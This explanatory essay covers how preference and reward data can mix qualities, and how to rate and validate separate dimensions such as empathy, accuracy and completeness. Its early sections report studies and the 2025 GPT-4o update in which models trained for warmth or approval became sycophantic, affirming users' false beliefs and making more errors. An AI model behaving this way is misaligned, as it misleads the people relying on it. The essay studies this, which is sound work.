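In ordinary preference data, a surface feature and the quality it accompanies don't always occur together. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested what language models infer when they do. Each trial describes a user's past choices between AI agents. The user might always prefer an agent that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. After 5, 20 or 40 such examples, the test question swaps the styles, so the agent that avoids harm now writes informally. The language model has to predict which agent the user would choose.

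Nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3, predicted the choice that matched the user's value only 30% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. No model got above 40% with the standard prompt. Extra examples made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 25%, and explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

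The other 70% aren't exactly mistakes, because the examples fit both readings equally well and a user could care about formal language, as the researchers acknowledge. Their human checks don't provide a benchmark for the task, because participants knew the user's value before predicting the choice. The 30% does show that these models usually favoured the superficial reading when the data supported both.

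The benchmark tests language models that are given examples in a prompt, not reward models, which learn from many thousands of labels by changing their parameters. Since reward models usually start out as language models, they might have the same leaning, but Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't train any to check. The models they tested also date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

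### A gain in warmth hides a loss in accuracy

Suppose an update makes a chat assistant's replies one point warmer and half a point less accurate, and judges give both qualities a weight of 1. The overall score rises by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so judges prefer the new replies 62% of the time. A developer who tracks only this win rate will record an improvement and release the update.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested whether warmth reduces accuracy in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The final version appeared in *Nature* as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026). They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot answers in a warmer style, with instructions to keep every fact, and trained five language models to imitate the rewritten answers. They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy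 theories and medical questions.

The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals' on average, and 8.6 points higher on the medical questions. The gap was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. The frightened patient might well do both. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so those tests would have done little to reveal the higher error rate.

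Training can damage a model whatever style it teaches, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on cold, terse versions of the same answers. The changes in these models' error rates ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease, which suggests that the warm style caused the damage.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They argue that the earlier work needed a control trained on the original answers, with their tone unchanged. The team trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, roughly ten times as many as before. Training on the original answers often lowered scores as much as training on the warm ones, or more. In Llama, both versions lowered accuracy on common misconceptions by 9 points. On a test of belief honesty,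 which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states, the original answers lowered scores by 16 points and the warm ones by 8. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between long conversations and short factual tests.

The two controls conflict, and neither study establishes why. Shi and colleagues used smaller models and far more training data, and many of their tests were multiple-choice, while Ibrahim and colleagues used open questions. Shi and colleagues' own results also suggest that warmth causes some of the damage. When they built a smaller training set to match the tests, most of the damage disappeared, but warm answers still lowered belief honesty in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. Answers with a tone suited to each task lowered it by 6 and 8 points in two models and raised it by 20 in the third.

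All of these experiments trained models to imitate example answers, without a reward model. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, only as a possible cause, that human raters may reward warmth over correctness and that models learn this from them. In a preliminary reinforcement learning experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a language model on a reward for empathy, with smaller terms for length and response quality. Empathy rose while factual recall and belief honesty fell. This is the predicted trade-off, but it comes from a single training run of one model.

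The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how such a loss can get past a company's checks. OpenAI reports that its tests before release generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, so the company had only their unease to weigh against the good results. It released the update, later called this the wrong decision, and said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

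The trial could not have settled the question, because users' approval is itself an overall preference. If flattery had raised the thumbs-up signal in training, it would have raised approval in the trial too. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that desirable qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

Unlike the laboratory studies, this case involves real reward signals in a product with hundreds of millions of users. It is still weak evidence about cause, and OpenAI's account includes no measurements of the flattery. The case also complicates the argument for separate scores, because OpenAI was already combining several reward signals. These didn't protect users because no one was measuring the quality that got worse.

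A separate score can also mix qualities if its definition mixes them. In another part of their study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked the language model Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write scoring rubrics for 20 desirable values. The supportiveness rubric gave points to responses that "validate" the user's views. The social harmony rubric favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on each rubric, with an AI judge supplying the rewards, and another on a rubric for the opposite of each value.

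The models trained on the desirable values gave undeserved agreement 39.9% of the time on test prompts designed to invite it, compared with 36.9% for the opposite rubrics and 37.9% for a neutral one. The gap was widest for supportiveness, at 6 points. These effects are small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce them. Among 20 values picked at random, some increased undeserved agreement and others reduced it. The AI judge scored responses directly, so the experiment didn't involve a trained reward model. But a reward model trained on scores from the supportiveness rubric would learn to reward agreement, even though the scores were labeled as supportiveness.

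## Define the dimensions and collect a rating for each

A separate score is only as good as its definition, as the supportiveness rubric showed, so the first step is to define each dimension. The next steps are choosing which replies to rate, choosing the form of the ratings, and reducing the influence of raters' general impressions on the separate scores.

### Definitions and boundary cases

Raters need to know what counts towards a dimension and also what doesn't. A boundary case helps with the second part. It is an example that could plausibly fall under two dimensions, together with a ruling on where it belongs. For the frightened patient, the definitions might look like this:

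| Dimension | What the rater judges | Boundary case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Does the reply acknowledge the patient's fear and respond kindly? | "I'm sure it isn't cancer" | The false certainty lowers accuracy. Empathy depends on whether the reply acknowledges the fear. |
| Accuracy | Are the medical statements in the reply true? | Reply B never mentions a colonoscopy | The omission lowers completeness only. |
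| Completeness | Does the reply cover what the test detects, what a positive result means and what to do next? | Reply A claims that the test detects cancer cells | Reply A covers the point but gets it wrong, which lowers accuracy only. |

Another team could reasonably decide that a wrong statement doesn't count as covering a point. But then one error would lower both the accuracy and completeness scores, and the two would correlate because of the rule, regardless of the replies. The NVIDIA dataset described earlier rates correctness and completeness on a single scale, which avoids this problem but makes it impossible to separate them later.

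The way guidelines treat refusals can change what a harmlessness score measures. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. A response that refuses ranks higher on harmlessness, and one that answers fully ranks higher on helpfulness. In *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a related project on models that also take images, the harmlessness score also measures helpfulness. Under its guidelines, annotators give a bare refusal a 0 for harmlessness, partly because it adds nothing helpful, and reserve scores of 2 and 3 for responses with detailed reasoning.

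Even a definition written by experts can need a boundary case. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025) worked with specialists in social work and psychiatry on seven principles for judging replies to counselling clients. Under the empathy principle, a good reply involves "acknowledging and validating the client's feelings and experiences". A reply should validate the patient's fear but not the belief that a positive test means cancer, and a hurried rater could reward a reply for endorsing both.

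### When raters read the same word differently

In *Position*, a paper on whether preference labels reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) note that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Asked which of the replies to the patient is more helpful, the first might choose B for its correct facts, the second A for its sympathy, and the third A for its advice to book a colonoscopy. The dataset would record a two-to-one vote for A. The three annotators answered different questions, so the split looks like a disagreement about values even though they might agree completely if asked about each quality separately.

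Psychologists call this measurement non-invariance. It matters because a developer might personalise the model if people want different things, but should rewrite the question if people have understood it differently.

Consistency checks don't reveal that annotators understand "helpful" differently. The annotator who reads it as "informative" will choose B again next month, and again if the replies appear in the opposite order. Each of the three annotators could be perfectly reliable. To find the difference, researchers have to compare annotators with each other. They can interview them about how they understood the word, or test for differential item functioning, which means checking whether groups of people who are alike on the quality being measured answer an item differently. An easier check is to include a few replies on which the readings conflict, such as a very kind reply that contains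 no information, and see whether the annotators disagree.

Consistency checks do catch other faults. In PRISM, a public dataset of people's ratings of AI responses, Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, one annotator rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 in one wording and 0 in another. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

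In the same dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the others did. When the researchers filtered out the highly inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So the choice of annotators can change many labels, and inconsistent annotators differ in their average rating, not just in how much their ratings vary.

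But a flipped label isn't necessarily better. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 will be very consistent, so the scale's upper limit may explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings. Removing annotators at random would also flip some close votes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. The filter also keeps anyone who consistently applies an unusual reading of "harmful", so it can't solve the problem with "helpful".

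### Replies on which the dimensions differ

When people compare two ordinary model responses, they seldom favor different responses on different dimensions. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI judges in seven languages, collected responses from five models to each instruction and had people compare them in pairs on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Annotators called 94.6% of the safety comparisons and 72.4% of the truthfulness comparisons a tie. They preferred one response on one specific criterion and the other response on another in only 225 of 2,205 pairs (10.2%). Each pair took 12 minutes on average at $25 an hour, or $5, so finding each pair with such a conflict cost about $49 in annotators' time.

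A selection rule can make conflicts even rarer. To build their dataset, PsyCoPref, Zhang and colleagues averaged each response's scores on the seven principles and kept training pairs whose averages differed by at least one point out of five. If one response is more empathetic and the other is clearer, their averages will often be too close for the pair to be kept. The rule yields dependable overall labels, but it discards many of the pairs that would help separate the principles.

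It is more efficient to construct the pairs. In the patient's case, a writer can produce a reply that is warm or flat, correct or wrong about what the test detects, and with or without the advice about a colonoscopy. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, in which no dimension correlates with any other. The eight versions form 28 pairs:

- 12 differ in one dimension, so they show whether raters can detect that difference and whether it changes their ratings of the other two.
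- 12 differ in two dimensions.
- 4 differ in all three.

Eight of the pairs differ in both empathy and accuracy, and in four of those the more empathetic reply is less accurate. This conflict rate of one half matches the rate Kobalczyk and van der Schaar calculated for uncorrelated qualities.

Rewriting has side effects, as the experiments on warmth and jargon showed. A warm version is usually longer, and a rater who likes length might rate it higher on completeness. The writer can keep the lengths similar, or at least record them. Mixing in some unedited responses also makes sense, because models may rarely write anything like the eight versions.

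### Scores or comparisons

Raters can score each reply separately, for example from one to five, or compare two replies on one dimension at a time. A score can show whether a reply is good enough, and it can be compared across questions. But raters use scales differently. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 AI judges grade the same 977 student essays. The judges' average grades differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all correlated about equally well with human grades (0.47 to 0.56). A comparison removes this difference if it is constant, because a strict judge who takes a point off every reply doesn't change the gap between two replies.

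AI judges' scores can also fail to distinguish between responses. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts and their responses. Scores for the same response varied from run to run, and scores across responses bunched near the top of the scale, so many responses tied.

Comparisons, however, have no zero point. A tie on truthfulness doesn't show whether both responses were true or both contained mistakes. Dai and colleagues addressed this by collecting two kinds of judgment. Annotators first checked each response against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe, so both responses in a pair could receive the same label. They then ranked the responses to the same prompt on harmlessness and on helpfulness. Doctors could likewise mark whether each of the patient's replies contains a medical error before choosing the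 more accurate one.

Asking people to mark errors first changed their overall scores in Hosking and colleagues' study. A developer who wants to know how people ordinarily weigh the dimensions should therefore collect overall preferences from different people, or before asking for the separate ratings.

### Repeats and "not applicable"

Raters should see some items again in a later session, some unchanged, some with the replies in reverse order, and some with the question reworded. Repeating an item unchanged tests whether the rater holds a stable view. Changing the order or the wording tests whether something irrelevant affects the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that even a small set of repeats gives useful information, though they don't know how small it can be.

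It also matters that different people rate the same pair independently. In PRIMEAPE, one annotator labelled each pair and a second person reviewed the label, so Mikhailov and colleagues couldn't measure how much independent annotators agree. For AI judges, reversing the order of the two responses is an especially useful check. The 12 judges in that study kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons after the swap. Running the same judge again on the same essay is less informative. Sunkavalli found that averaging repeated grades made them more stable but did not make them as accurate as human grades.

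Raters also need a way to decline to score a dimension. Suppose a reply to the patient reads only, "That sounds frightening. Would you like to talk it through?" It makes no medical claims, so a rater who has to score its accuracy might choose five because nothing is false, one because nothing is true, or three to be safe. The correct answer is "not applicable". It should be separate from "I can't tell", which a rater without medical knowledge might need for reply A, and from a tie, which means that the rater compared the replies and found them equal.

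People use an "N/A" option when they have one. In PRISM, participants rated how much each of several attributes had mattered to their choice of a response. In conversations with no set topic, 21% of the answers about values and 19% of those about representing diverse viewpoints were "N/A". Without that option, the form would have collected numbers in those cases too, and an analyst couldn't have told them from real judgments.

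### Halo, and qualities that really go together

Thorndike noticed the halo effect in ratings that supervisors and army officers gave their subordinates. Ratings of traits such as intelligence, physique and character correlated more strongly, and more evenly, than he thought the traits could. He attributed this to the raters' general impressions of each person.

Later psychologists, including William Cooper in 1981, pointed out that such a correlation can also be real. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, report that correctness and overall helpfulness correlate at 0.94 in human ratings of responses in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. We can't tell from the correlation alone whether raters let one impression decide both ratings or whether a response with wrong facts is seldom much help.

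The constructed replies allow a direct test for halo. If doctors compare two versions of reply A that differ only in the sympathetic opening, and rate the warmer one as more accurate, the difference in accuracy ratings is halo, because the facts are identical.

Researchers who can't rewrite the material need a statistical method. Sunkavalli used one on Brazilian exam essays, which the AI judges graded on five competencies. It begins with a model that predicts how likely a judge is to give grade k rather than the grade below:

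log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − α − δ − ρ − τ_k

Here θ is the essay's quality, α the judge's severity, δ the difficulty of the competency, ρ a small adjustment for which of the judge's repeated gradings this was, and τ_k the difficulty of reaching grade k. The model predicts high grades for a good essay on all five competencies, so it already accounts for the correlation that general quality produces. The residual is the actual grade minus the predicted one. If a judge grades an essay higher than predicted on one competency, and tends to do the same on the other four, the residuals correlate. The halo statistic is the average of those correlations over the ten pairs of competencies.

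The statistic is only as accurate as the model, which assigns each essay a single level of quality. A real link between two particular skills therefore also stays in the residuals and counts as halo. So does a judge's sincere view that an essay is better overall than the other graders thought.

Sunkavalli wrote down in advance a plan to compare the AI judges with trained human raters. The human ratings came from English essays with a different set of traits, and in that comparison the judges' halo came out at or above the human range. Sunkavalli then had the judges grade the same English essays on the same traits and fitted one model to everyone's grades. The result reversed:

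| | AI judges | Trained human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Different essays | 0.15 to 0.49 (mean 0.26) | 0.00 to 0.07 on one English set, 0.26 on the other |
| Same essays, first English set | 0.07 to 0.36 (median 0.19) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Same essays, second English set | 0.27 to 0.58 (median 0.37) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Adding the AI judges to the model raised the human raters' halo from 0.00–0.26 to 0.36–0.59, even though their grades were the same in both analyses, so halo figures from different studies are not comparable. Sunkavalli ran the second comparison after seeing the first and considers the question unresolved until someone repeats the comparison with a plan fixed in advance.

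### One dimension at a time

If a judge's general impression spreads across scales filled in together, asking for one scale at a time should reduce the spread. Sunkavalli tested this by having six inexpensive AI judges grade 125 essays with a separate call for each competency. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six judges improved. This test was also not in the original plan, but it compared the same judges on the same essays, so it avoids the problem with the human comparison.

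Lower halo doesn't guarantee better ratings. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had three inexpensive language models judge 5,003 pairs of a response and a criterion, both with one criterion per call and with the whole rubric at once. The accuracy of Jev, a cheaper kind of judge that outputs only probabilities, differed significantly from that of the language models in 8 of 27 comparisons when they judged one criterion at a time, and in 7 when they judged whole rubrics. With either method, the AI judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on all seven sets of graded criteria. Separate calls evidently don't remove the mistakes that judges share, though the study didn't measure halo.

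Mikhailov and colleagues also found no gain from giving each criterion its own call. Their score for agreement with human labels, averaged over 12 AI judges, fell by 0.2 points out of 100. It fell by 3 points when the judges also had to write a reason before each verdict.

These results are compatible with a real reduction in halo. The PRIMEAPE annotators judged all five criteria for a pair in one sitting, so their own labels may contain halo, and an AI judge with less halo could agree with them less. The constructed replies could show whether halo fell, which agreement with these labels can't do.

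For AI judges, the case for separate calls is still fairly good, since they are cheap and reduced halo in the one direct test. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about 1.8 times as much for separate calls with two of the models and 1.2 times as much with the third, whose bill also depended on which provider handled the requests. Human raters can rate all the replies for empathy and return later to rate them for accuracy, or different people can rate different dimensions, but both approaches mean paying for extra reading.

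### Asking people what mattered to them

One shortcut is to skip the separate ratings and ask people which qualities they care about. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM to test how well the answers match what people reward. Before talking to any model, 1,396 participants rated how important attributes such as factuality, safety, creativity and helpfulness were to them. They then rated 29,347 responses from 21 models, usually comparing up to four responses to the same prompt.

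The researchers measured seven of the surveyed attributes with text proxies, simple features that a program can calculate. They counted numbers and capitalised words as a proxy for factuality, and cautionary phrases as a proxy for safety. They also measured five features that the survey hadn't asked about: length, lists and headings, positive tone, praise for the user, and refusals or disclaimers.

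Length had the strongest association with the ratings. An increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.6 more points on a 100-point scale, while the same increase in cautionary phrases went with almost no change. Differences between models and in display position explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. Adding the seven text proxies raised this to 22.6%, and adding the five unasked features in place of the proxies raised it to 23.1%.

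The count of numbers and capitalised words was a poor measure of factuality, because it had almost no relation to how factual participants found a response. Participants did find longer responses more factual, so they may have rewarded length because they took it as a sign of information. The results therefore don't show that people care about length more than facts. We can't tell from these data whether the information was correct.

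Stated priorities looked more meaningful when Chen and colleagues replaced the text proxies with other participants' perceptions of each model. People who gave an attribute high priority tended to give higher ratings to models that others perceived as strong on it. The average coefficient was 0.93 rating points, compared with 0.08 for the text proxies, which was indistinguishable from zero. The seven perceived attributes had an average correlation of 0.92 across the models, which again could reflect a halo effect or a real link between the attributes. After the researchers removed the variation that the attributes shared, the association fell to 0.29 but was still clear.

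Asking for reasons after each choice had similar limits. The reasons closely matched participants' own ratings of the response on the same attribute, but hardly matched the measured features. Participants gave their reasons and ratings together, after the conversation, so one may have influenced the other. A doctor who chooses reply A "because it was accurate" may be reporting her impression honestly but have missed the error about cancer cells.

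More concrete comments were more informative. Participants who asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. Even so, no personal information improved predictions of new choices by more than 0.13 percentage points. Questions about priorities can help researchers decide which dimensions to measure, and questions about concrete features such as length may be worth adding, but neither can replace a rating of each reply.

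### Two datasets with separate judgments

Dai and colleagues compared separate judgments of helpfulness and safety with a single overall preference, using responses from the same round of data collection. Annotators agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness, 66.5% on safety, and 61.7% on the overall preference. When the researchers checked a tenth of the work, they approved at least 90% of the separate judgments and less than 80% of the overall ones.

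This suggests that narrower questions are easier to answer consistently. It doesn't show that annotators kept the two dimensions apart, because the same people ranked both and could have let their impression of one affect the other. Annotators also needed training to separate the dimensions, since early consultations revealed that crowdworkers might struggle with the artificial division. The researchers wrote two guides with examples, and 70 of about 200 candidates passed a qualifying test. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports that models trained on separate preferences outperformed those trained on a single one, but their training methods also differed.

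PsyCoPref has ratings on more dimensions, but they come from GPT-4o, which scored four responses to each client on one principle at a time. Two professional therapists then checked 200 pairs, giving a preference on each principle and overall. They agreed with each other on 174 pairs. One agreed with the dataset's labels on 184 pairs and the other on 170. Those labels record which response had the higher average score, so the agreement supports the overall ranking but is little evidence that GPT-4o's empathy scores measure empathy. The pairs were also relatively easy to judge, because Zhang and colleagues had kept only those with a large score gap.

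### What the ratings cost

The published costs vary mainly with who does the rating:

| Source | Raters | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues | Trained crowdworkers | $7.02 to $9.09 an hour |
| Mikhailov and colleagues | Experienced annotators, who also wrote a reason for each of five judgments | $25 an hour, or about $5 a pair |
| Zhang and colleagues | Therapists | About $60 an hour, $1,500 each in total |
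| Sunkavalli | AI judges | About $460 for 110,571 calls, or 0.4 cents a call |

For the patient example, a developer might take 50 health questions and write eight versions of a reply to each, 400 in all. If three people rated each reply on three dimensions, they would produce 3,600 ratings, and repeating a tenth of them would bring the total to 3,960. At one minute per rating and the therapists' rate of $60 an hour, the ratings would cost $3,960. An AI judge could produce the same number in separate calls for about $16.

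Experts need to rate accuracy and most of completeness, but patients are arguably better judges than doctors of whether a reply to a frightened person is kind. The developer could also have an AI judge rate all 400 replies on every dimension and have people rate only a sample the same way, so that the sample has ratings from both the AI judge and people.

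## Test the ratings with a multitrait-multimethod matrix

Once people and an AI judge have rated the same replies, a developer can check whether the scores for empathy, accuracy and completeness measure three different things. Ratings from a single source aren't enough, because a high correlation between two scores could come from a halo effect or from a real link between the dimensions. Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring several dimensions, which they called traits, by several methods and comparing all the correlations in one table, the multitrait-multimethod matrix.

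### The four kinds of correlation

Suppose doctors and an AI judge each rate 400 ordinary replies to health questions. The figures in this matrix are invented.

| | Doctors: empathy | Doctors: accuracy | Doctors: completeness | AI: empathy | AI: accuracy | AI: completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors: empathy | (0.80) | | | | | |
| Doctors: accuracy | 0.70 | (0.80) | | | | |
| Doctors: completeness | 0.65 | 0.72 | (0.80) | | | |
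| AI: empathy | **0.60** | 0.40 | 0.38 | (0.95) | | |
| AI: accuracy | 0.40 | **0.45** | 0.42 | 0.80 | (0.95) | |
| AI: completeness | 0.38 | 0.42 | **0.50** | 0.78 | 0.85 | (0.95) |

The cells are of four kinds:

- Same dimension, same method (in brackets). These are reliabilities, which the developer gets by having the doctors or the AI judge rate the replies twice.
- Different dimensions, same method. The doctors' scores for empathy and accuracy correlate at 0.70.
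- Same dimension, different methods (in bold). Campbell and Fiske called these the validity values.
- Different dimensions, different methods. The doctors' empathy scores and the AI judge's accuracy scores correlate at 0.40. They have neither a dimension nor a method in common, so they give a baseline for the validity values.

In real data, the correlation between the doctors' accuracy scores and the AI judge's empathy scores would differ slightly from 0.40. This example uses 0.40 for both correlations to keep the arithmetic short.

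### The criteria in order

Campbell and Fiske judged a matrix by four criteria:

1. *Convergence.* The validity values should be clearly above zero and large enough to justify going on.
2. *Cross-method comparison.* Each validity value should be higher than the baseline correlations in its row and column.
3. *Within-method comparison.* Each validity value should also be higher than the correlations between that dimension and the others when the same method measures both.
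4. *Pattern.* The dimensions should be related to one another in the same way whichever methods measure them.

The invented ratings pass the convergence test. With 400 replies, the standard error of each validity value is at most about 0.04, so 0.60, 0.45 and 0.50 are all far from zero. If accuracy had failed, the reason might have been that the AI judge couldn't check medical facts, that the doctors were missing errors too, or that "accuracy" covered several unrelated skills.

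They also pass the cross-method comparison. Empathy's validity value of 0.60 is well above its baselines of 0.40 and 0.38, and completeness's 0.50 is above 0.42 and 0.38. Accuracy's 0.45 is only 0.03 above its baseline with completeness, 0.42. The standard error of that difference is 0.02 to 0.03 even if the 400 replies are independent, so accuracy may have passed by chance.

All 12 within-method comparisons fail. The doctors' empathy scores correlate more strongly with their own accuracy scores (0.70) than with the AI judge's empathy scores (0.60). The gap is much wider for the AI judge's accuracy scores, which correlate at 0.85 with the judge's completeness scores and at 0.45 with the doctors' accuracy scores.

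Accuracy and completeness have the highest correlation in every part of the matrix, and empathy and completeness have the lowest, so the pattern holds. This isn't strong evidence, since three correlations can be ordered in only six ways. Marsh and colleagues describe an index for larger matrices, which is the correlation between the two methods' lists of correlations between dimensions. Here it is 0.88. They also compare each method's average correlation between dimensions, which here is 0.69 for the doctors and 0.81 for the AI judge.

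### What the failed comparison says about halo

The cross-method comparison suggests that the scores contain some information about each dimension, though the evidence for accuracy is weak. The within-method comparison suggests that something else affects the scores more than the dimensions do, possibly the rater's general impression or a preference for long replies.

Campbell and Fiske estimated the size of such an effect by subtracting the baseline from the matching within-method correlation. For empathy and accuracy, that gives 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 for the doctors and 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 for the AI judge. These estimates are comparable only if the doctors and the AI judge are similarly reliable, which they aren't here.

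One of the matrices they collected, from Mayo, shows halo very clearly. Mayo had peer ratings of 166 people's intelligence and effort, along with objective measures of both. The peer ratings of the two traits correlated at 0.66, although the objective measures correlated at only 0.10. Rated intelligence also correlated as strongly with measured effort as with measured intelligence (0.46 for both). Without the objective measures, the 0.66 could have been mistaken for a real tendency of clever people to work hard.

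Failing the within-method comparison is common. Campbell and Fiske thought it typical of research on individual differences, and most of the variables in their own made-up example fail it. So a developer needn't throw the ratings away, but using the AI judge's three scores as separate rewards would mostly reward the same thing three times.

### What counts as a different method

Two methods can be more or less different from each other. Campbell and Fiske advised varying the source of the data, the role of the people who provide it, and the scoring procedure.

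Suppose the doctors score every reply and later compare pairs of replies on one dimension at a time. To correlate the scores with the comparisons, the developer has to turn the scores into differences between replies. Comparisons remove the effect of a strict or lenient rater, but the two methods still share most of their errors, because a doctor who doesn't know what the stool test detects will make the same mistake both times.

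Counts by other experts are much more independent. One expert could check every claim against a medical reference and count the false ones, another could count the required points a reply covers, and a third could count the sentences that acknowledge the patient's fear. A general impression of the reply would then have less influence on the scores. All three counts are necessary, because an error count alone would give one validity value for accuracy and nothing to compare it with. Counting sentences is a crude way to measure empathy, so patients' ratings might work better for that dimension.

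AI judges and doctors count as different methods, but two similar AI judges barely do, because they may have been trained on much of the same text and share the same preferences. Two prompts given to one model are even more alike, so their agreement is close to a measure of reliability. If both judges overrate long replies, every correlation between them rises, including the validity values. The validity values can still be compared with the baseline, but their absolute size means little.

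In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), 25 language models described their own personalities, and both people and a panel of three AI judges rated how the models behaved. The study used the human ratings as the main standard because AI judges might share biases with the models.

People and AI judges can share biases too. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) predicted the labels in five public datasets from the surface form of the responses alone. The predictions matched 55 to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models. A person and an AI judge may therefore agree partly because both respond to length or formatting in the same way.

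### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio

Checking dozens of correlations one by one is tedious, and a few exceptions can make the result hard to interpret. The heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) reduces the cross-method part of the matrix to one number for each pair of dimensions. It divides the average baseline correlation between two dimensions by the geometric mean of their validity values:

HTMT = average correlation between different dimensions across methods / √(validity value of one × validity value of the other)

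If a dimension had several validity values because there were more than two methods, their average would go into the formula. The worked matrix gives:

| Dimensions | Calculation | HTMT |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy and accuracy | 0.40 / √(0.60 × 0.45) | 0.77 |
| Empathy and completeness | 0.38 / √(0.60 × 0.50) | 0.69 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0.42 / √(0.45 × 0.50) | 0.89 |

The ratio estimates how strongly the dimensions correlate after correcting for noise. Suppose each score is the true dimension multiplied by a loading, plus independent noise. For empathy, the loadings are a for the doctors and b for the AI judge. For accuracy, they are c for the doctors and d for the AI judge. If φ is the true correlation between empathy and accuracy, the validity values are ab and cd, and the two baseline correlations are adφ and bcφ. The geometric mean of the baselines is φ√(abcd) and the denominator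 is √(abcd), so the ratio is φ.

The standard HTMT uses an ordinary average of the baselines, which gives exactly φ if each dimension has the same loading under both methods. *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) says this is unlikely in most studies and proposes a revised ratio that uses geometric means throughout. Both versions give the same answer in the worked matrix because the two baselines for each pair are equal.

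A ratio near 1 means that two dimensions are hard to tell apart. The usual limit is 0.85, and only the accuracy and completeness pair exceeds it, at 0.89. Some researchers allow 0.90, which would let this pair pass. Both limits are conventions, so a confidence interval around the ratio is worth having. Recalculating the ratio on many random resamples of the replies provides one.

The developer could check whether raters follow the rule that a false statement lowers only the accuracy score and an omission lowers only the completeness score. The sample may also contain too few replies that are accurate but incomplete, or complete but inaccurate. If raters follow the rule and the sample has enough of these replies, merging the two scores would lose little information.

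The ratio leaves out the within-method correlations, so empathy and accuracy pass at 0.77 even though the AI judge's scores for them correlate at 0.80. They may be separate qualities that this judge can't tell apart. The ratio is also valid only if the methods share no bias. If a shared preference for long replies added 0.10 to every cross-method correlation, the ratio for empathy and accuracy would rise from 0.77 to 0.81.

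### Correct for unreliability

Noise makes correlations smaller, so careless ratings can make two dimensions look separate. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out a correction for this early in the twentieth century:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

*Poolwise* (2026) reports that a single annotator's ratings in HelpSteer2 agreed with the other annotators' ratings at 0.63 for correctness but only 0.26 for coherence. If we treat these figures as reliabilities with independent errors, a single annotator's ratings of the two could correlate at no more than √(0.63 × 0.26) = 0.40, even if correctness and coherence were the same quality. A developer who saw a correlation of 0.40 might conclude that raters had distinguished the two qualities.

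In the worked matrix, correcting for reliability removes an apparent difference in halo between the doctors and the AI judge. The average correlation between dimensions was 0.69 for the doctors and 0.81 for the AI judge, but dividing by their reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.95 gives 0.86 and 0.85. The doctors' halo was just as strong, but noise in their ratings lowered the raw correlation.

The ratings still fail the within-method comparison after the correction. Accuracy's validity value rises from 0.45 to 0.52, but the correlations between accuracy and completeness also rise, to 0.90 for the doctors and 0.89 for the AI judge.

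Spearman's formula assumes that errors in the two scores are independent. A doctor who misreads a reply may lower all three of its scores, which will make the corrected correlation too high. If the AI judge's reliability were 0.80 instead of 0.95, the corrected correlation between its accuracy and completeness scores would be 0.85 / 0.80 = 1.06. A correlation can't exceed 1, so a result like that is a sign of shared errors.

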